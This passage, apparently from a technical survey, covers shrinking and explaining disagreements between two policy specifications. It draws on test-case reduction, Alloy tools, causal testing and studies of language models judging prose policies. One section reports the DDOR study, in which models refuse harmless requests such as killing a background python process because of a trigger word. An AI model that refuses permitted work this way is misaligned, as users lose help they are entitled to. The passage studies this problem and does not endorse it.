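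A reducer that has only the disagreement test can use Holmes and colleagues' blocking method, which deletes the facts of the first minimal case from the original scenario one at a time. Here the disagreement remains only when "encrypted" is deleted, and shrinking then leads to the signed agreement. Blocking can still miss cases when rules have exceptions.

Some lists of minimal cases would be too long to read. The earlier example of a login with twenty warning signs had 184,756 minimal cases, and the policy owner would learn more from the description "any ten of the twenty signs" than from a list of them.

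### When a large difference looks like a rounding error

Hypothesis' *The Threshold Problem* describes another way a correct minimal case can mislead. A user, Ned Batchelder, was testing whether the error in a calculation stayed below a limit, given as 0.5 for illustration. Hypothesis reported a failure with an error of 0.500001. Batchelder assumed the cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, but the error could be arbitrarily large. Hypothesis had shrunk the example until the error was barely large enough to fail the test.

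Hypothesis was working as intended. When a test fails because a score exceeds a threshold, and larger inputs tend to score higher, the simplest failing input usually scores just above the threshold. The developer considers such examples misleading even though they "technically demonstrate the right problem".

Spending limits have the same problem. Suppose A forbids payments over $500, B forbids payments over $5,000, and someone finds that the two disagree on a payment of $4,800. A reducer that lowers the amount will stop at $500.01. The table compares this with a much smaller disagreement.

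| A forbids | B forbids | Payments on which they disagree | Shrunk case |
|---|---|---|---|
| over $500 | over $5,000 | $500.01 to $5,000 | $500.01 |
| $500 or more | over $500 | exactly $500 | $500 |

The two shrunk cases differ by one cent. But in the first, the specifications disagree about a tenfold increase in what an agent may spend, while in the second they disagree about whether a $500 limit includes $500 itself.

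The Hypothesis developer ran into the problem again after adding a deadline that makes slow tests fail. Shrinking led to tests that only just missed the deadline. Because running times vary, a test that took 201 milliseconds at first might take 199 when Hypothesis replayed it to display the failure. Hypothesis then reported the test as unreliable, which happened to a user testing the web browser qutebrowser.

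The solution was to raise the deadline during shrinking to halfway between the real deadline and the longest running time seen so far. The same approach would work for the $4,800 payment. With a temporary limit of $2,650, halfway between $500 and $4,800, the reducer would stop at $2,650.01, which a policy owner would be unlikely to mistake for a rounding problem.

The developer also proposed a more general remedy, which was only an idea at the time. Users could give Hypothesis a score for each example. If the score changed drastically during shrinking, Hypothesis would shrink the original example again while keeping the score closer to its original value, and then show both results. The evidence for the problem is limited to these two incidents, which do not show how often it misleads people.

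When the rules are available, a solver can find both the smallest and the largest amount on which the specifications disagree. For the two spending limits, these are $500.01 and $5,000. Reporting both shows the policy owner how far apart the limits are, which a single example cannot do.

### When no small case exists

Some disagreements only appear in large scenarios, as do some compiler bugs. A compiler keeps values in a processor's registers and moves some of them to memory when the registers run out. A program can only trigger a bug in that step if it uses enough values at once to fill the registers. Similarly, a program can only trigger a bug in how the compiler handles long jumps if it has enough code to jump across. Only a small minority of compiler bugs seem to need large programs, but those programs are hard to work with, and a better reducer would not make them smaller.

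Rules about counts can cause the same difficulty. Suppose A limits an agent to 100 requests an hour and B limits it to 120. The smallest scenario that distinguishes them has 101 requests. A tool could make the scenario easier to read by showing identical requests as one line with a count, but it cannot remove any of them.

A limit on the size of scenarios can hide such a disagreement altogether. Alloy searches only up to a set number of objects of each type, three by default. In *The Power of “Why” and “Why Not”*, Nelson, Danas and colleagues (2017) say that these limits are usually well under ten, and cite the *small scope hypothesis* that small examples are usually enough. A search limited to ten requests would find no difference between the two request limits, and a user might take this as proof that A and B agree.

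The direct remedy is to allow more objects than the largest count in either rule set. Porncharoenwase, Nelson and Krishnamurthi point out in *CompoSAT* that raising an upper limit never loses explanations that a lower one would have revealed. However, the time to generate scenarios tends to grow exponentially with the limit.

It takes less work to lower the constants in the rules, as RATest does. If the limits are lowered to two and three requests, three requests are enough to show the difference, although both original rule sets would permit them.

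### Which parts of a minimal case may vary

A minimal case is a single example, so readers have to guess how far it generalises. When some of the Alloy students saw a cell that referred to itself, they guessed wrong and banned only self-loops. A tool can reduce the guesswork by changing one part of the case at a time and checking whether the two specifications still disagree.

The tool could add the five deleted facts back to the minimal encryption case, one at a time. Adding "confirmed", "weekday", "large file" or "signed agreement" makes no difference, but adding "urgent" ends the disagreement. The tool could then report to the policy owner that the urgency of the request matters and that the day and the file size do not.

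Several tools generalise failing inputs in a similar way. Hypothesis has an "explain" phase that varies parts of a shrunk example and marks those that can take other values. DDSet uses the input's grammar to replace such parts with placeholders, so its result describes a family of failing inputs. Alhazen learns a decision tree that predicts from an input's features whether the program will fail.

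Changing one part of a scenario at a time can mislead readers about what may vary. A change to "urgent" ends the disagreement when made alone, but not when made together with a change to "confirmed", so the tool's result would make the condition for disagreement look stricter than it is.

If B had another rule that forbade sending large files on weekdays, adding either "large file" or "weekday" to the minimal case would preserve the disagreement, but adding both would end it. A tool therefore has to test facts together as well as separately before reporting that several of them may vary.

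### Near misses in causal testing

Showing a minimal case next to a near miss can also make it more informative. dd finds near misses by deleting parts of an input. Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2018), in *Causal Testing*, also change values. Their tool, a plug-in for the programming environment Eclipse, starts with a failing test and generates many inputs similar to the one that failed. It runs the test on each and tries to find three passing inputs as close as possible to the failing one. It can also compare what the program did on each input.

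They illustrate the idea with a mapping service that gives wrong directions from New York to an address in Montreal. A developer might suspect the accented letters in the street name, the length of the route or construction work on a bridge. The tool shows that directions to the same address are correct from Toronto but wrong from Boston. All the failing routes cross the US-Canada border, and none of the passing ones do. The program also calls a metric conversion function on a failing route but not on a very similar passing one.

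Johnson and colleagues tested the tool with 37 people, 34 of them students. Each participant worked on six real bugs from a Java library, three with the plug-in and three without. The researchers asked what had caused the test to fail and what the participant had changed to fix it, then judged whether each answer was correct.

| | Without the plug-in | With the plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cause | 88 of 110 (80%) | 96 of 112 (86%) |
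| Correct repair | 80 of 86 (93%) | 80 of 83 (96%) |

This is weak evidence that near misses help. If the plug-in made no difference, a gap at least this large in how often participants identified the correct cause would still arise about one time in six. On two of the six bugs, participants identified the cause slightly less often with the plug-in. They also took longer on average to repair five of the six bugs with it, perhaps because they had more information to read.

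The participants themselves were more positive, and 20 of the 37 rated the similar passing tests "very useful". They were less enthusiastic about the records of what the program did, and 18 marked at least one kind of record as "not useful". The researchers had chosen only bugs on which the plug-in worked.

To find out how often the method would apply, Johnson and colleagues examined 330 bugs in four Java projects. They could not judge 191 of them because they did not know the projects well enough. Of the other 139, they thought the method would produce a near miss for 99 and help a developer with 76. For 47 of those 76, they estimated that the search would need to run overnight or on more powerful computers. They did not check these judgements with developers.

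Causal testing assumes that a small change to an input does not change the correct result. If it does, the test may pass when it should fail. Comparing two specifications avoids this problem, because each is evaluated separately on the changed scenario.

However, near misses may not reveal either of two causes when each alone is enough to produce the disagreement. With both exemptions in B, the nearest near misses to the eight-fact scenario lack "external", "personal data" or "confirmed", so none of them reveals an exemption. Shrinking first and then looking for a near miss to each minimal case works better. Removing "encrypted" from one minimal case, or "signed agreement" from the other, gives a file that both rule sets forbid sending.

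### Asking why a fact is present or absent

A reader cannot tell from a minimal case which rules require its facts, or which rules would apply if someone added a fact. Nelson and colleagues built Amalgam, an extension of Alloy, to answer such questions. A user can select any fact and ask why it is present or absent.

Amalgam changes only that fact and leaves the rest of the scenario alone. If the new scenario still satisfies the specification, the fact didn't have to be as it was. Otherwise, the fact is *locally necessary*. To explain why, Amalgam traces each broken rule down to the parts that the change turned from true to false, and collects the conditions that made the rule apply.

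These conditions are the fact's provenance. They hold both before and after the change, and together with the specification they imply the original fact.

A fact can have several explanations. In one example, every node in a tree must have exactly one color, and a node is blue if and only if it has at most one neighbor. For a tree with two blue nodes, Amalgam gives two separate reasons why the first must be blue: every node needs a color, and this node has only one neighbor.

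A policy owner could use Amalgam on a disagreement by making "A forbids and B permits" the specification, then asking why "urgent" is absent from the three-fact case about encryption. The answer would be B's second rule. Since "confirmed" is also absent, that rule would forbid the sending if the request were urgent.

Amalgam works less well on the two exemptions in the eight-fact scenario. Changing either one alone preserves the disagreement, so neither is locally necessary and Amalgam would produce no explanation for either. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be "excessively local". In their example, a faulty rule prevents a tree from having more than one node. If a user asks why there is no second node, Amalgam returns only the requirement that every node be connected to the rest of the tree. To identify the faulty rule, it would have to add a node and its connections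 at the same time.

Nelson and colleagues ran Amalgam on the first two scenarios from each of 22 specifications. Most facts had only one or two explanations, but one fact in a specification of a network program had 41. Finding explanations usually took only milliseconds. Two of the specifications described the differences between a pair of software class diagrams, so they are the closest match to a disagreement between rule sets. In both, the median fact had one explanation, and the maximum was nine in one and four in the other. These results cover how many explanations there were and how long they took to find. The earlier studies of students and crowd workers gave mixed evidence on whether provenance helps people.

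### Choosing scenarios that show more of the rules

Amalgam explains a scenario that the user already has, but that scenario may never trigger the rule the user needs to see. Porncharoenwase and colleagues give the example of an email address book. One rule requires every name in the book to have an entry, and another forbids a name from leading back to itself. With at most three objects of each main type, Alloy finds 21 different scenarios. A tool that shows only minimal scenarios would show just one, an empty address book, where neither rule has any effect because there are no names.

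Their tool, CompoSAT, tries to show every way in which the rules force a fact to be true or false. It works in four steps:

1. Generate as many scenarios as the time limit allows.
2. Use Amalgam to find the explanations for the facts in each scenario.
3. Treat explanations that differ only in the names of objects as the same, and drop any that a more complete explanation already covers.
4. Choose the smallest set of scenarios that includes all the remaining explanations.

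For the address book, CompoSAT chooses two scenarios, the empty book and one that contains names. The second can also reveal a mistake. Suppose the author meant to allow empty groups and require entries only for individual aliases, but wrote a rule that covers all names. No scenario with an empty group will appear, and the author may not notice their absence. In CompoSAT's second scenario, Amalgam can show that the rule forces a group to have an entry. With Alloy's usual order, the user would not reach such a scenario until the sixth.

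The table shows results for four of the 30 experiments that Porncharoenwase and colleagues report.

| Specification | Scenarios | Minimal scenarios | Explanations missing from minimal scenarios | Scenarios CompoSAT needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address book | 21 | 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Allowed by the first class diagram only | 385 | 5 | 6 of 80 | 4 |
| Allowed by the second class diagram only | 70 | 1 | 38 of 63 | 6 |
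| Family tree | 768 | 768 | 0 of 37 | 1 |

The two rows about class diagrams are the most relevant because their scenarios are distinguishing scenarios. In one direction, the minimal scenarios show most of the explanations, but in the other, the only minimal scenario misses more than half of them. Listing all the minimal cases would reveal a second exemption in B, but it can still leave out much of what the rules do.

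Minimal scenarios missed some explanations in 23 of the 30 experiments. In three specifications of computer memory, they missed every explanation. They covered the explanations well when the rules were so strict that every scenario was minimal, or when no rule depended on a condition that a scenario could leave unmet. Even then, they could be inefficient. All 768 family-tree scenarios were minimal, but one of them showed every explanation.

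The results strongly support Porncharoenwase and colleagues' argument that minimal scenarios skip conditional behaviour. The experiments measured the coverage that CompoSAT is designed to maximise, so they don't show that people understand a specification better with the tool. Full coverage of some large specifications took many scenarios, up to 19.

Another weakness of coverage is that it depends on the rules as written. If the author forgot a rule, no scenario can show what that rule would have done. This should matter less when comparing two specifications, since a rule missing from one may be present in the other.

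When B has both exemptions, two scenarios are enough to cover every way the rules force a fact in the disagreement "A forbids and B permits". One is the minimal case, with "external", "personal data" and "encrypted". The other has "external", "personal data", "signed agreement", "urgent" and "confirmed". A reducer would delete the last two facts because the disagreement does not need them. A policy owner who sees them can ask what happens if the user has not confirmed, and will find that B then forbids sending despite the signed agreement.

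## Experiments where a language model applies the rules

Because A and B are formal rules, a program can evaluate them exactly. Many specifications are written in ordinary prose, such as a company's usage policy or a *model specification*, an AI developer's description of how its models should behave. A tool can apply these by giving a large language model the rules and a description of the scenario, then asking whether the rules permit the action. The disagreement test does this once for each specification and compares the two verdicts.

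A language model can answer the same question differently on a second try, so the test may show a disagreement that does not exist. The scenario in these experiments is also text, so deleting a word can change the meaning of the words around it.

### Scenarios that divide the models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for difficult scenarios. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation. For each pair, a language model wrote a user request in which the two values conflict. They then added versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other, which tripled the number of requests. More than 410,000 remained after filtering.

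Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and an automated step matched each response to a point on this scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more. For example, six scores of 1 and six of 4 give 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged on over 70,000.

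These disagreements are between models and need not come from the specifications. To look for a link, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. All five responses failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and on 5.1% of those that divided the OpenAI models. The researchers interpreted such failures as a sign of contradictions or ambiguities in the specification.

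The size of this effect depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. All five responses failed in 9.7% of the highest-disagreement scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Any two judges agreed on only 68–77% of responses. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

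Their method has no shrinking step, and no later published study appears to have shrunk a scenario on which a language model's readings of two prose specifications differ. In one of their requests, a user with 30 minutes asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. A reducer could remove the deadline or the board and check whether the models still diverge.

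In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing two specifications. They give GPT-5 pairs of policies and ask it for cases that comply with one and violate the other. They use these cases to measure how ambiguous each policy is, not to explain a particular difference between two policies.

### Unsteady readers and ambiguous rules

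Dong and colleagues' measure separates two reasons why verdicts on a case conflict. They ask each reader whether the policy permits the case and whether the policy prohibits it. Answering "yes" and then "no" scores 1, "no" and then "yes" scores 0, and any other combination scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average score, the disagreement on the case is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which ranges from 0 to 1.

The disagreement is 1 both when every reader scores 0.5, because none can tell what the policy implies, and when half score 1 and half score 0, because each is certain but they contradict one another. Repeating a test can help when a reader's scores vary between runs, but it cannot settle which of two consistent readers is right.

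Language models often differ consistently in how they apply the same rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five language models judged responses against 56 rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios tested. Telling a model to read a rule narrowly or broadly also led to opposite verdicts on some scenarios. Whether a scenario distinguishes two sets of prose rules therefore depends on the model that applies them, so a report should name that model.

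The same model can also judge inconsistently. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), models used written principles to choose between responses. When a model applied the same principles again, it made the same choice only 80.5% of the time.

### Sixty chances to be wrong

A reducer runs its test many times, so even a small error rate matters. Suppose a reducer tries 60 candidates on which the specifications agree, and each run falsely reports a disagreement 5% of the time. The chance that it rejects all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so it has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one by mistake.

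One remedy is to run the test five times on each candidate and use the majority result. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.12% of the time, and the chance of at least one false acceptance falls to about 7%. This takes 300 runs instead of 60, or about 190 if the reducer moves to the next candidate once three runs agree. Each run needs two readings, one for each specification.

Another option, which takes fewer runs, is to repeat the test only when it reports a disagreement, and accept the candidate only if every repeat reports one too. The table compares these rules, assuming the test also misses a real disagreement 5% of the time.

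| Rule for accepting a candidate | At least one false acceptance in 60 | Runs for the 60 | Chance of rejecting a real disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | 95% | 60 | 5% |
| majority of five | 7% | 300, or about 190 with early stopping | 0.1% |
| two runs in a row | 14% | about 63 | 10% |
| three runs in a row | 0.7% | about 63 | 14% |

A false rejection usually leaves an unnecessary fact in the final case. A false acceptance is worse, because the reducer continues from a scenario on which the specifications agree and may end with a case that shows no disagreement. Requiring three runs in a row is therefore sensible when model calls are expensive.

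The 5% rate may be optimistic. If a model applied two specifications that agree as inconsistently as it applied the principles above, a single run would report a false disagreement 19.5% of the time. With a majority vote over five runs, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 60 candidates would be about 96%. Lowering it to about 7% would take 19 runs per vote. Choosing between responses is a different task from applying a policy, so the true rate has to be measured for each pair of specifications and each model.

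### Errors that repetition does not remove

All these figures assume the errors are independent. If a model misreads a rule the same way every time, five runs are no better than one.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found errors of this kind. They had models judge whether an AI agent's actions complied with a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three people checked that each rewording was equivalent. The new wording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes seen when a model judged the same case again. For three of the four main models, moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the front had the largest effect. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent wording.

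This matters when two specifications differ in style as well as content. B's exception for encrypted files might change a model's verdict partly because of where it appears in the text. A team could measure this effect by comparing the model's verdicts under A and under a reworded copy of A, since any disagreement is an error. In the same study, the newer and larger model GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes from rewording, so the choice of model can make a large difference.

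Errors can also be mostly in one direction. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared the small model GPT-5.4 Nano with the larger Opus 4.6. In 93% of the cases where their labels differed, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not, often because Nano matched harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed. A model that ignored the encryption exception would label the sending as forbidden under both A and B, and repeating the question would not reveal the disagreement between the specifications.

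Varying the wording of the scenario can help. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) tests each of its ten scenarios in 21 equivalent wordings, each with the answer options in both orders. This takes 42 queries per scenario, which is manageable for ten scenarios but a lot for every candidate in a reduction. A reducer could run this check only on the final case.

Another check compares a model's verdict on a response under the whole specification with its verdicts under each rule separately. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) counts a model as inconsistent if the model judges that a response breaks one rule but complies with the full set. The separate verdicts would also identify the deciding rules, which a reducer needs for a pinned test.

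### From a question to the word "did"

Researchers were shortening inputs to language-processing models long before these experiments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important to a model's answer, as long as the answer stayed the same. Most of the shortened inputs made no sense to people, although the researchers had expected the remaining words to explain the answer.

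In one example, a model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The table gives the average length of the reduced inputs and how people scored on the same tasks.

| Dataset | What the models shortened | Average length after reduction | People's score, original | People's score, reduced |
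|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | questions about a paragraph | 2.27 words | 81 | 32 |
| SNLI | a sentence that may follow from another | 1.50 words | 76 | 28 |
| VQA | questions about a picture | 2.30 words | 76 | 41 |

The SNLI scores are for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. When people compared the reduced inputs with versions that had words removed at random, they chose each almost equally often.

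Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models had never been trained to give low confidence on meaningless input, so their confidence did not fall when a question became unanswerable. After the SQuAD model was trained further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, its shortest questions grew to an average of 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

The reducer preserved the answer, as its test required, but the test did not check whether the question still made sense. A reducer for prose scenarios could fail in the same way by ending with a few words that get opposite verdicts under the two specifications but don't describe a situation a policy owner could judge.

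### Delta debugging on prompts

More recently, *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies ddmin to current language models to find out why they refuse harmless requests. Its reducer deletes whole sentences until one is left, then deletes words from it. After each deletion, it sends the remaining text to the model, and a second, smaller model checks whether the response is a refusal.

For "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the reducer returns "kill". This shows which word can trigger a refusal, but "kill" on its own could mean killing a person rather than stopping a program, as it does in the full question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may refuse a fragment for a different reason than it refused the original request, a problem known as slippage.

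The 994 fragments obtained with GPT-5 are easier to interpret than "did". All of them concern sensitive topics. Some are clear phrases, such as "access restricted data", and others are broken, such as "some questionable methods taxes?" These results are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because a single alarming word can be a real reason for a refusal but cannot be a question about a paragraph. The study did not test whether people could tell from a fragment why the model had refused.

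The reductions took few model calls, about 11 for requests averaging eight words and 18 for requests averaging 18 words. To check the refusal detector, three people labelled 400 responses. The detector had missed no refusals, but six of the 200 responses it classified as refusals were not. Detecting a refusal is much easier than deciding whether a policy permits an action.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shorten the worked examples in a prompt that teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their reducer accepts a deletion only if the model still gives the expected output on two tasks both times it attempts them. If the second attempt differs from the first, the result counts as unresolved. Across six models, each run at two levels of randomness, the reducer removed an average of 65.3% of the text.

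The repeated check did not catch every unstable result. With their shortened prompts, four of the six models reproduced the expected output in all ten further runs at the lowest level of randomness, but only three did at the higher level.

Shortened prompts also did not always work on other models. The prompt produced with Qwen-2.5-32B at the lowest level of randomness had about 63 tokens and gave no usable output on any of the other five models. The prompt produced with Gemma had about 90 tokens and averaged 96.7% accuracy on the other models. By analogy, a scenario reduced with one model may contain too little for another model, or a person, to see the disagreement. Checking the final scenario with a second model would reveal this.

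*SkillReducer* (2026) applies ddmin to the clauses of a description that helps an agent decide when to use a skill, testing whether the agent still makes the right choice. Like the shortened worked examples, this reduces the instructions and leaves the cases unchanged. The same approach could shrink two long policies to the clauses behind one disagreement, which would complement a shorter scenario.

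### Shortening agent transcripts

An agent's transcript records the steps it took, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. *TRIM* (2026) minimizes the transcripts of coding agents to remove unnecessary code from their work. It checks each candidate by running the task's software tests, so no language model has to judge it. One version makes a single pass at each level of detail, and another repeats until the result is 1-minimal. The baselines include delta debugging on the agent's code changes and a second agent that tries to shorten the work without an algorithm.

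*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) shortens transcripts while an agent is still working, to save money. Simply deleting material did worse than every version that used a language model to condense it. Deletion lowered the agent's success rate by 7% and increased the number of steps by 14%. A later step can depend on information in an earlier one.

Neither method looks for disagreements between specifications, but a transcript could serve as a scenario for comparing two policies on agent behaviour. Deleting a step might then make the transcript invalid, since an agent that never opened a file could not have sent its contents.

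### Deleting words and deleting facts

The running example could appear in prose as "The user asks the agent to send a file with personal data to an external recipient. The file is encrypted. The request is urgent, and the user has confirmed it."

If a reducer deletes the second sentence, the text no longer specifies whether the file is encrypted. One model may then treat the file as unencrypted, while another may treat the question as open. In the list of eight facts, by contrast, deleting "encrypted" always means that the file is not encrypted. Deleting single words from the text can cause worse errors. Removing "not" from a sentence such as "the user has not confirmed it" would reverse a fact that B depends on.

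A safer method keeps the scenario as a list of facts, deletes facts from the list, and writes new text from the remaining facts for each candidate. Every candidate is then a complete description, much as regeneration keeps random inputs valid. The writer can state each deleted fact as false ("the file is not encrypted", "the request is not urgent"), but that leaves eight statements to read, so the text hardly gets shorter. A single sentence saying that anything not mentioned is false keeps the text short, but the model has to apply that sentence correctly.

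*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) comes closest to this method. Nine language models each translated ten provisions of EU law into logical trees. Language models also matched the concepts in different trees. A solver then searched for minimal patterns of facts on which two translations disagree. Because the solver uses logic to test for disagreement, that test has no noise.

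Their minimal patterns differ from the minimal scenarios described so far. A pattern, called a *prime implicant*, fixes some facts as true or false and leaves the rest open. The translations must disagree however the open facts turn out, and no smaller part of the pattern may guarantee this. The disagreement over encryption in the running example has two such patterns:

- external, personal data, encrypted, not urgent
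- external, personal data, encrypted, confirmed

Like the earlier solver formula for this disagreement, the patterns include the condition on urgency that the three-fact scenario leaves unstated.

Some pairs of translations had thousands of patterns. Vernie and Grabmair grouped the patterns by where in the trees the disagreement began, and chose the one in each group with the fewest fixed facts. This left 148 patterns, with at most 25 for each provision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these out as short stories for a legal expert.

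One story concerns a company that sells police a system for inferring people's race from their faces. Four translations of the EU's AI Act prohibit it and four do not, because their interpretations of an exception for law enforcement differ. Legal commentators disagree about the same exception, so the case shows a real ambiguity in the law. The story also mentions a medical use, which is not part of Vernie and Grabmair's explanation of the split. Writing a pattern as a story can therefore bring back some of the irrelevant detail that minimization removed.

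It can also change the facts. Vernie and Grabmair did not measure how closely the stories follow the patterns, and they warn that an expert could be judging a case unrelated to the actual disagreement. A tool could guard against this by asking another model to list the facts in each story without seeing the pattern, then comparing that list with the pattern.
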